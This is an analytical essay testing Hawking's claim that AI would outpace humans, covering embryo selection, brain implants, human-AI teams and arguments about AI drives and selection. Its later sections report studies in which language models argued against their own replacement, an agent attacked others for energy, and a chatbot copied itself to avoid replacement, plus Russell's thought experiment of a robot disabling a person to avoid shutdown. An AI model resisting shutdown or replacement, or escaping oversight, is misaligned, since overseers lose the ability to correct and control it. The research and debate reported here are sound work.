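The sibling ceiling is the most relevant because parents choose among sibling embryos. Scores that include rare variants might exceed it. But six points is less than the average eight-point difference between one person's results on the same test taken twice within a month. The typical IVF patient has only about five embryos, and some of the best fail to implant or survive. After allowing for these losses, the 2016 analysis estimated that the realistic gain from that year's scores was 0.39 points in one group of patients and 0.68 in another.

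Companies nevertheless sell the service. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, Nucleus Genomics offers to screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict traits including intelligence. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, the highest is only about seven points above the average.

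*Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that fertility clinics do not offer the screening as standard care and that professional societies have warned it is not ready. *Foretelling the Future* points out that most of the data come from models, not from following children. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared choosing embryos by genetic risk of breast cancer with choosing them by the usual grading of quality. The chosen embryos typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether such a difference would affect a child's health.

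Repeating the selection would produce larger gains. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, cross these to make new embryos, and start again. Shulman and Bostrom called this iterated embryo selection and thought each round might take six months or less. Twelve rounds would then fit into six years and might raise the selected trait by several standard deviations. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that genetic methods might eventually produce a population whose average member is cleverer than anyone who has ever lived.

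Nobody can yet reliably make human sperm and eggs from stem cells, so the method remains theoretical. The 2016 analysis estimated that development would take more than ten years and that the first embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million. The children would also be less closely related to the parents who raised them. *New Paper*, a note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, suggested that iterated selection might be the only biological enhancement strong enough to matter before full AI arrives. It left open whether the effect would be good, since cleverer people might also build dangerous AI sooner.

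Genetic enhancement could therefore free humans from the pace of natural selection without letting them match machines. If every couple gained 11.5 IQ points in every generation, average ability would rise about eight times as fast as in the earlier example of strong natural selection. But each generation would take 24 years, six for iterated selection and 18 for the child to grow up. That is enough time for 16 of Hawking's 18-month doublings, a factor of more than 65,000. IQ points can't be converted into doublings, so it is more useful to compare how often each side can revise its design. Humans are slower because each revision requires waiting for a child to grow up.

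D'Agostino notes in *Optimized Offspring* (2026) that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford, while the effect on the species remains unclear. If enhancement worked well, the result might resemble Hawking's 1996 scenario, in which improved humans leave the others behind, with or without AI.

### Brain-computer links

In 2001, in the text Angelica published, Hawking urged a direct connection between brain and computer, which would not have to wait for a new generation. In his reply to the first press reports, which Angelica (2001) circulated as *Hawking on AI dominance*, Ray Kurzweil argued against every genetic route, including gene therapy for adults, which would remove the 18-year wait. He wrote that electronic circuits were already a hundred million times faster than the connections between brain cells, so a brain built from better DNA would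 still be made of slow cells.

Kurzweil proposed sending microscopic robots into the brain, where they would communicate wirelessly with its cells and add trillions of new connections. But he thought that even this would keep humans level with AI for only a couple of decades, until about the middle of the century. Only the electronic part of the combined mind would keep growing. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected such a mind to end up more than 99.999 per cent non-biological. Kurzweil didn't object to this, because he regarded machine intelligence as a continuation of human civilisation, but someone who doesn't share that view could say that humans would still be superseded, though slowly and with their consent.

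Actual devices are much more modest. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, places a chip in the skull and runs thin electrode threads into the brain. Software translates the activity of nearby cells into commands for a computer. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in November 2026 the company had more than 30 participants and permission from the US regulator for a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. The regulator has not approved the implant itself. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment and loss of sight, but none that aim to make healthy people more intelligent.

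Brain implants have reached speeds that are impressive for patients. In 2024 Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, controlled a cursor at about 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for the company's engineers using an ordinary mouse. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. A year later Nicholas Card and colleagues in California reached 97.5 per cent accuracy with a man who conversed at about 32 words a minute. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, and Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, describes people using implants at home at speeds approaching that.

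All of these systems restore an ability that most people already have. In *The Merge*, Vance reports that Musk sees Arbaugh's implant as the beginning of a future in which humans and machines become one. That future requires an implant that outperforms a healthy person's eyes, ears, voice and hands. Bostrom doubted that implants would do this because, according to the reading-group summary, he thought that surgery was risky, the senses were hard to beat, and the brain probably had other bottlenecks. People also could not simply download knowledge from one another, because each brain stores its concepts in its own way.

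In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology compared typing, speaking, video games and memory contests, and found that people think and act at about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in around a billion. If deliberate thought is that slow, a faster brain-computer link would carry little more information to the computer. The figure depends on how one counts bits, and an implant might someday help the brain with work that never reaches conscious thought. No existing device does this, so the link Hawking considered urgent in 2001 has not yet helped anyone keep up with AI.

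### People working with AI

People can also work with AI through an ordinary screen, which requires no surgery and takes effect at once. According to The Independent's *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons*, Mark Bishop believed that computers could never have some human faculties, such as understanding, and that this leaves a "humanity gap" between any AI and a human mind. He argued that a person working with an AI will therefore always be more powerful than the same AI alone, and concluded that the gap rules out Hawking's runaway process.

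Chess was the favourite example of people and computers working together. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and the following year played a match in which both players could consult computers. In a 2005 "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at managing their computers. Prescott (2015), in *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind*, relied on such results when he wrote that the best players in the world were human-computer teams.

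The advantage did not last. Early programs misjudged certain positions, and a person who knew their weaknesses could correct them. As the programs improved, people found less to correct. The engine Zor won a freestyle tournament in 2017 without human help. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, nearly all games at the top level now end in draws. A person can do as well as the engine by accepting its every move, but Bishop promised that the two together would do better than the engine alone.

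A weaker partner can make a team less accurate than its stronger member alone. Suppose that a machine answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 26 per cent of the questions, and the machine is right in 69 per cent of those cases. If the person settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the team's accuracy is 85 per cent. To beat the machine, the person has to pick the right side more than 69 per cent of the time. If the machine improves to 99 per cent, that threshold rises to 96 per cent. So the person may know things that the machine doesn't and still lower the team's accuracy, because they can't tell when to rely on that knowledge.

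Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams did better than the stronger partner alone when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text or images. In a trial published the same year, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written careful instructions for the model, so some of the doctors may have used it badly.

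Those experiments used older AI and short tasks. People still add a great deal to long research projects. Levent Alpöge steered Claude for months towards the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and models left alone in Epoch AI's test fell far short of the human technique. So for now Bishop is right about research, the work that matters most for Hawking's argument. But the models lacked judgement about which ideas to try and honesty about their results, and it is hard to see why those gaps should be permanent. Bishop thought they would be, on the grounds that machines can never understand anything, but a machine can do a job well whether or not it understands it.

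Even a permanent gap would not prevent an intelligence explosion, because a person and an AI could keep designing better AI together. In the discussion of Bostrom's book, one reader argued that a team of humans with ever better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would come from the AI. The first reader agreed, but maintained that human initiative would put it to use.

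Prescott's own argument differs from Bishop's and is stronger. He expected that a hostile AI would have to outwit people and all the AI loyal to them. People wouldn't have to improve any machine's performance for this to hold, but they would need loyal machines about as capable as the hostile one and a way of knowing which machines are loyal. Neither requirement has much to do with the speed of human evolution.

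### A limit on brains

Hawking's premise that humans are limited by slow biological evolution is close to true of unaided human brains. Schooling and nutrition have raised test scores, and genetic selection might raise ability by a few points a generation, but nothing available in 2026 lets a brain redesign itself as fast as engineers redesign software. But this version of the premise does not support the conclusion that humans couldn't compete, because humans have relied on more than their unaided brains since before the invention of writing.

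The premise could instead cover humanity together with all the tools and institutions it controls, including AI. In that case, the premise is false as long as the most capable AI systems work for people, because humanity's total ability grows at least as fast as theirs. It becomes true only if those systems stop working for people, or if people no longer understand them well enough to direct them. Whether humans are limited then depends on whether they can keep control of AI, a question that Hawking and his co-authors had raised in the Independent and that biology alone can't answer.

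Slow human thinking still limits a partnership between people and machines. If a project takes nine days of machine work and one day of human checking, making the machines a hundred times faster cuts the total from ten days to about 1.1, nearly all of it spent on checking. A rival who skipped the check would finish in about two hours, twelve times sooner. People could keep the slower arrangement indefinitely if nobody gained by abandoning it, so the force of Hawking's point about biology depends on how much competition there is.

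## Whether AI systems would compete with humans

Ecologists define competition more strictly than Hawking did. Two organisms compete when both need the same thing, there isn't enough for both, and whatever one uses is no longer available to the other. Deer and rabbits that share a meadow compete for grass only when it is scarce, as in a dry summer. Ecologists call this exploitation competition, and it can happen without the animals ever meeting. In interference competition, one animal drives another away from food or territory.

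Under this definition, a machine that outdoes people at every mental task competes with them only if both need some of the same things and those things are scarce.

### What people and AI systems both need

AI systems and people both need electricity, land, water and metals, though AI systems don't need food or oxygen and people have little direct use for specialised chips. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres, which run much else besides AI, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption. People can build more power stations, so this need not cause shortages, but six doublings would bring data centres' use to about as much as the whole world used in 2024. Electricity becomes scarce when demand grows faster than supply, and more intelligent machines would add to demand only if they used more power.

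AI systems can also compete with people for paid work, though the effect on wages is a question for economics. Influence is harder to share than electricity because its supply can't be increased. If a person and an AI system disagree about a decision, only one of them can have the final say. The clearest example is whether people can turn an AI system off.

Hawking's anthill example doesn't quite fit the definition of competition. The dam and the ants occupy the same valley, but the ants do nothing to delay the dam. Ecologists call a relationship that harms one side and leaves the other unaffected amensalism. An AI that barely noticed people could harm them in this way, and calling this competition would overstate their effect on the AI.

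### The biologist's question

A biologist raised the main objection to Hawking's premise in 2015, during the Reddit session that Tegmark reproduces. The biologist wrote that Hawking's fear seemed to assume that AI would act like a new species, competing with people for the same resources or changing the planet in ways that humans and other life could not survive. But species compete, the biologist argued, because billions of years of selection for high reproduction have left organisms "optimized to 'take over' as much as they can". The biologist saw no reason to think that an AI would be interested in reproducing at all, and asked what Hawking thought it would be interested in and why that was necessarily a threat great enough to outweigh the benefits of creating "a sort of benevolent God".

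Hawking agreed that people should not assume an AI would have the goals of an evolved creature, and wrote that a designed AI "can in principle have any drives or goals". But he drew on an argument by Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, to say that an extremely intelligent AI "will probably develop a drive to survive and acquire more resources", because both would help it achieve whatever other goal it had. "This can cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away," he added. He gave nearly the same answer to another user, who had asked whether an AI would have a will to survive and reproduce. He did not weigh the threat against the benefits in either answer, though elsewhere in the session he expected human-level AI to be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity".

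Hawking's reply replaces the premise the biologist had attacked. Evolved creatures compete because their ancestors left more offspring than their rivals, but the AI in the reply competes because it has a goal and can work out what would help achieve it. Survival and resources are then instrumental goals, sought because they help with almost any other aim. The AI needs no interest in reproducing, so the biologist's objection doesn't apply to the new premise. But it would seek survival and resources no more strongly, and for no longer, than it pursued the goal they served. Hawking also worded the reply more cautiously, using "probably" and "can", whereas he had told the BBC that humans "would be superseded".

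### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even AI systems with harmless goals would behave harmfully unless people designed them with care. His favourite example is a robot that only wants to play good chess. In a talk of March 2008, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. The rest follows in a few steps:

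1. A robot that is off plays no chess, so staying on serves its goal.
2. More computing power would improve its play, and so would money, which according to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) could buy chess books and tutors.
3. The robot takes the actions that best serve its goal.
4. It therefore resists shutdown and tries to acquire resources.

The argument applies beyond chess because the basic resources, which Omohundro listed as "space, time, free energy and matter", are useful for nearly everything. People need them too. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off (Omohundro, 2016, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*). He also described the drives as tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted", so he left open whether designers could remove them.

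Omohundro also argued that powerful systems can be expected to pursue their goals consistently. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would drive in circles, wasting time and fuel, and a rival could charge it for every leg. An AI able to change its own design would have an incentive to remove such weaknesses. This is a good reason to expect consistency, but a consistent goal can still be narrow. A system whose only goal concerns its next chess move can be consistent and have no reason to care what happens after that move.

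### Intelligence without a survival instinct

Several scientists have made the biologist's objection at greater length. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) described intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal itself comes from somewhere else. Despots want to dominate, he wrote, because natural selection shaped certain circuits in the human brain, and people who expect the same of a clever machine are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's leading AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence helped our ancestors gain power over one another but doesn't create the desire for power, any more than horns do. They cited orangutans,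 which are very intelligent but live largely alone, and whose females do not seek dominance. Since AI systems never had to survive natural selection, they argued, their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015) rejected Hawking's claim about the end of the human race, arguing that computers don't mind being switched off. He conceded that machines that had to compete for electricity to survive might become self-interested.

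These points are a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings a lust for power, but they don't answer Omohundro, whose argument also assumes that intelligence can serve any goal. He and Pinker disagree about what happens when a system discovers that being shut down would prevent it from achieving its goal. In 2015, Pinker thought engineers would have plenty of time to add safeguards because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". That was a reasonable view then, but it is a poor basis for reassurance in 2026.

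The two sides debated in a 2019 Facebook thread, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Stuart Russell, Hawking's co-author in the Independent, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell pointed out that the best plan always includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or an instinct for survival.

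A little algebra makes it easier to see what the others disputed. Let a delivered coffee be worth 1, and let *p* be the probability that the person switches the robot off first. Let *f* be the probability that an attack on the person fails and the robot never delivers the coffee, and *c* a penalty that designers set for attacking anyone. Leaving the person alone is worth 1 − p on average, and attacking is worth 1 − f − c. The robot attacks if

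p > f + c.

In Russell's example *f* and *c* are zero, so any risk of shutdown is enough. Zador objected that *f* would be large in practice, because people would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. LeCun objected that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would leave out *c*, and compared it to leaving the brakes off a car. Russell replied that companies set bad objectives all the time, citing Facebook's pursuit of clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had since changed that objective. Both were right about Facebook, but its engineers could change the objective because the software did nothing to stop them. A penalty must also cover every route to the same result. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could shield its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell replied that he wanted to avoid that outcome too.

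The formula connects competition with Hawking's point about speed. If *p* is 1 per cent and *f* is 5 per cent, the robot leaves people alone even with no penalty. If a more capable robot lowers *f* to 0.1 per cent, only the penalty protects them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the same reasoning to bargains. People might make a deal with a self-preserving AI that was useful and too weak to overpower them, but the deal would probably last only until the AI became strong enough to take over.

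In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the general argument but doubts that it predicts much, because one often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A fleet of vans, for example, would help a delivery firm but not a chess player. He thinks the argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are the ones Hawking had in mind. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical, concluding that none of the leading defences of the idea supports a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. Hawking's "probably" therefore needs support beyond Omohundro's argument, including evidence about the goals of real systems.

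### Whether AI systems have lasting goals

LeCun also replied to Russell that the robot's interest in survival would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes this further in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that the word "goal" covers two very different things. An animal's goals are lasting drives that belong to a single self and that it carries into every situation, while the goals people give to software are narrow, temporary and tied to a context. A language model that received no requests would stay idle indefinitely.

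Boudry draws on the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that current systems have "responsive agency", meaning that they apply intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. Drexler also points out that one AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief job and then stop. It is hard to say what in such a product would want to survive. Boudry accepts that selection among AI systems could produce lasting drives, but sees no reason to think that intelligence alone would.

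This is a better objection than Pinker's, because it denies the first step of Omohundro's argument instead of the conclusion. But it describes today's products, which companies are trying to change. A customer who wants an agent to run a project for a month wants it to keep the same aim throughout, and a shutdown at any point in that month would interfere with that aim. One reader of Boudry's essay made this point, adding that the length of task agents can handle doubles about every seven months. A goal can also last without any single machine lasting as long. A company keeps its aims while its employees come and go, and a changing set of models could do the same if each one passed its instructions and notes to the next.

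### What chess programs show

Chess programs partly test Omohundro's own example. The best have been far stronger than any human for years, and none has ever resisted shutdown or tried to get money. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical post on a Utrecht University blog, takes Omohundro to be describing the kind of AI that already exists. On that reading, the programs refute him. They show at least that a goal and superhuman skill in pursuing it are not enough to make a system protect itself.

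A chess program chooses only among legal moves. It has no representation of its own off switch and no move that would affect it. Within the game, though, something like Omohundro's drives does appear. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, rewarded only for the final result. It still learned to value extra pieces, which help with almost any plan for winning, and to sacrifice them when that won the game. A program can therefore gather resources on the board while nothing outside the game affects its choices. Chess can't show what happens when a system's knowledge and actions extend to the computers it runs on and the people who control them.

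### Tests on language models

Language models are a better test, because their training text contains many descriptions of shutdowns and replacements, and many of them can operate a computer. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 of them. They gave each model benchmark scores for an AI system in use and for a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. They told the model in one prompt that it was the system in use, and in another that it was the replacement. The scores stayed the same, so a model that judged only by the evidence would give the same answer in both roles. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model argued against switching when told it was the system in use, and for switching when told it was the replacement.

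Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. Rates ranged from 3.5 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 77.7 per cent, for a version of Grok 4 Fast that answers without reasoning first. When cast as the system in use, many models made up drawbacks to switching that they dismissed as trivial in the other role. A low rate doesn't always indicate good judgement. In a related test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with worse scores.

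The rates also changed a great deal with the wording. The researchers added single instructions to the prompts of two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model:

| Addition to the prompt | Rate, standard version | Rate, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests before your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
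| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 points between runs even without any addition, so its smaller changes may be noise. Migliarini and colleagues see the 32 per cent that remained after an explicit instruction to accept replacement as evidence of an objective that competes with instructions. But a model that argued for whichever side the prompt assigned would produce much the same pattern. The researchers also asked the models to judge as outsiders, and found that these verdicts mostly matched the ones given in the role of the replacement. That doesn't rule out the other explanation, because a model assigned to defend the better system has no need to distort the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that the test measures choices and not the motives behind them.

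Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, came closer to testing competition in the ecologist's sense. They placed AI agents on a grid where every action used energy and an agent that ran out died. The prompt set no goal but listed the possible actions, including sharing energy and killing another agent to take its energy. In the harshest test, two agents began side by side with little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. Adding one sentence that told GPT-4o it was a player in a simulation game reduced its attack rate to 16.7 per cent. The agents attacked only other AI agents, not people, and the rates are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests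 only about six trials each.

In another test, agents had instructions to fetch treasure that lay beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o obeyed in every trial when the path was safe but in only a third when it was poisoned. This differs from the behaviour Omohundro predicted, because an agent that avoided the poison could never reach the treasure, so its survival served no goal in its instructions. GPT-4o's behaviour looks more like the instinct of an evolved creature, and Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models absorbed it from human writing. If so, Hawking conceded too much to the biologist, since engineers design language models but train them on text by creatures that evolved. However, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 entered the poison every time, so not all models behave this way.

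Critics think such results mostly reflect role-play. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares them with the old search for language in apes, in which researchers expected to recognise the ability when they saw it. It argues that in many tests, researchers ask a model to play a role in which misconduct serves an assigned objective, then treat the misconduct as the model's own. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) checked a story told by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Transcripts of a similar test showed that researchers had told the model to promote renewable energy at all costs and that "nothing else matters". Hinton replied that any agent able to form subgoals will realise that it has to survive. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell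 answered that people don't work like that, since someone who agrees to fetch a coffee doesn't first try to gather all the world's resources.

The transcripts pose a problem for both of them. The researchers gave the model an extreme goal but did not tell it to survive, so its behaviour fits Omohundro's claim that survival follows from a goal. But it doesn't show that a model would have such a goal without being told to. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) similarly concludes that self-protective behaviour can arise as a side effect of competent work towards a goal, even in a system that doesn't value survival for its own sake. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two other well-known studies and rates their evidence for self-preservation as positive but weak. One of those studies put 16 models in a crisis where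 a harmful act was the only way to protect their goal, which may have tested problem-solving more than a wish to survive.

Whether AI models have a survival goal or are only playing a role matters less to Hawking's argument than it seems. Mitchell herself told Quanta Magazine that an AI with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing". The two explanations differ on how often such harm would happen. A model with a survival goal would act on it whenever its survival was at stake, while a model playing a role would do so only when something in the situation prompted it, and could stop when someone changed a sentence. Wording has large effects on the models tested so far, which favours the role-playing explanation for those models.

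### Humans and AI as two teams

Competition for resources doesn't divide humans from machines the way Hawking's sentence does. Ecologists usually expect competition to be fiercest within a species, because its members have the most similar needs. Similarly, two companies that train AI want the same chips, engineers and customers, and each consists of people and machines working together. A town and a data centre that bid for the same electricity are competing even if no AI wants anything, because the company that owns the data centre wants the electricity.

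Hawking described a rivalry of this sort in the same Reddit session. Asked about unemployment, he said that everyone could live in luxury if people shared the wealth that machines produce, but that most could end up "miserably poor" if the machines' owners successfully lobbied against sharing it. He thought the trend was towards the second outcome, in which most people would lose out to the owners. In the Facebook debate, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio shared this concern and worried that AI would concentrate power in a single person or organisation whose interests differed from the common good.

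AI systems may not all be on the same side either. LeCun proposed using specialised machines to police any that went wrong, which would put AI on both sides. In the test with real benchmark results, Migliarini and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 per cent of trials, but accepted replacement by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, although Claude had the better scores. GPT-5.1 also favoured its own maker's next model, so neither model treated AI systems in general as its own side. The researchers can't tell whether this preference comes from training text about product families or from deliberate tuning.

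AI systems could still side with each other against humans. If many of them had lasting goals, humans' ability to switch them off would threaten them all, giving them a shared interest despite their other differences. People could also lose influence without any such alliance, if companies that skip human checks outcompete those that keep them. Each company would still include both people and AI, but the people would make fewer and fewer of the decisions.

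## Whether natural selection could act on AI systems

The biologist who questioned Hawking in 2015 assumed that AI systems have no evolutionary past, and Hawking based his answer on instrumental goals rather than evolution. But if natural selection began to act on AI systems, they could acquire a drive to survive as animals did, whatever goals their designers gave them. This would also change Hawking's contrast between humans and AI, because both would be evolving, humans over generations that last decades and AI systems over generations that last perhaps minutes.

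### Lewontin's three conditions

Natural selection doesn't require DNA. Darwin himself extended the idea to languages, and in 1970 the American geneticist Richard Lewontin stated its requirements in terms that fit anything that multiplies. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote his three conditions, which amount to these:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
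2. Differences in reproduction: some kinds of individual survive and multiply more than others.
3. Heredity: offspring tend to resemble their parents in whatever makes them multiply more or less.

A population evolves by natural selection only if its members vary, pass on their traits, and reproduce at different rates because of those traits. Most computer viruses spread at different rates but don't evolve this way, because they copy themselves exactly and so produce no new variants for selection to act on.

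AI systems vary. Two language models can differ in their weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what a model does), in the standing instructions their owners give them and in the tools they can use. There is also heredity, because companies reuse one model's architecture, data and training methods in the next, and a hobbyist who publishes an adjusted version of an open model passes on nearly all of its weights. Models reproduce at different rates, since a popular one runs in many copies and has many successors, while people soon stop running an unpopular one. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, counts even imitation as heredity, because the mathematics of selection requires only that each generation resembles the one before.

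*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The author replies that this can't happen unless computers learn to copy themselves completely without human help. Lewontin's conditions are less strict. A flu virus evolves quickly even though it can't copy itself without the machinery of a living cell. AI systems could likewise evolve while people copy them, though who does the copying greatly affects which traits spread.

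### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. His argument has five steps:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will act on AI systems.
2. Competition among companies and armies weakens human control, so designers' intentions matter less and less to which systems spread.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour.
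4. The circumstances in which animals evolve altruism are unlikely to exist between AI systems and people.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore be selfish, and if they are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

Hendrycks illustrates the second step by imagining some companies that tell their AI agents not to break the law, and others that tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it tends to win business, and other companies copy it. Human checks disappear in a similar way, because paying people to check an agent's work looks wasteful after a year in which nobody has had to correct it.

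His evidence is the history of AI. In 1997 Deep Blue played chess by explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. The deep-learning systems that replaced such programs are far more capable, but nobody fully understands how they reach their answers. This shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but not that they would give up obedience as easily, because a customer may not mind an opaque product but will usually return one that doesn't follow instructions.

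In the third step, "selfish" describes what a system does and implies no motive. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no intentions, but it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. In Hendrycks's best example from computing, which works the same way, operators can easily turn off one AI system, but another has become so much a part of their daily work that turning it off would cause chaos. The second is more likely to survive and have successors, even though people make every decision and none of them wanted a system that resists shutdown.

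Elsewhere Hendrycks uses "selfish" more loosely, writing that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. A steam drill that replaced workers would also meet that standard. Evidence that systems selfish in this broad sense are spreading would therefore not show that they resist control.

The fourth step relies on the biological finding that altruism evolves mainly between relatives or between partners who can return a favour. AI systems are not our relatives, and Hendrycks expects that a machine that outperforms people at everything would gain little from their help.

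Hendrycks adds that selection could act very fast, since millions or billions of AI generations might fit into one human lifetime. That depends on what counts as a generation. In the earlier example, a variant with a 10 per cent advantage took 72 generations to spread from one in a thousand to half the population. If a generation means a major new model and a company releases three a year, 72 generations take 24 years. His figures apply only to things that can multiply without a new release, such as prompts, small pieces of code or systems that copy themselves.

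### Cowen's complaint

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen responded that he didn't understand why Hendrycks found his own paper so convincing. He reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and he thought such a figure needed a formal model of the kind biologists and economists use all the time. He wanted the model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to include principal-agent contracts, which reward an agent according to results so that it gains by doing what its employer wants.

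The contracts would work only if an AI wanted something that people could give it or withhold, and it is unclear whether today's systems do. The point about human choice is stronger, although Hendrycks partly addresses it. He lists usefulness first among the traits that help an AI spread, then adds that merely appearing useful would also help. But he doesn't work out which would help more.

A very simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that selfish systems would leave 1 + s copies for every copy an obedient system leaves, because their users get better results. Suppose too that testers find and discard a share d of the selfish ones in each generation. The ratio of selfish to obedient systems then changes each generation by a factor of

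(1 + s)(1 − d),

and the selfish ones spread if d < s / (1 + s).

To stop the spread, testers have to catch at least one selfish system in eleven if the advantage, s, is 10 per cent, and one in three if it is 50 per cent. Cowen would say that s is probably negative, because customers avoid ruthless agents. If so, selfish systems die out even without testing. Hendrycks expects s to be positive, because agents under weaker constraints can do more. Nobody has measured s or the share of selfish systems that testers catch, so an estimate above 80 per cent can't rest on this argument alone.

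### Domestication

The most thorough reply to Hendrycks comes from Maarten Boudry, the philosopher who doubts that AI systems have lasting goals, and Simon Friederich, a philosopher at Groningen. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" between steps of his argument. His first step needs only the minimal definition, which dog breeding also satisfies. His third step, that selection produces selfish creatures, is true of blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce, but often false of breeding.

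One framework for this question comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2009 that processes can be more or less Darwinian. He compared evolving populations along dimensions that include how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own characteristics rather than luck. Animals that inherit small random changes from their parents are a clear case of a Darwinian process. Human empires are a marginal case because they grow and shrink but don't have offspring in any definite sense.

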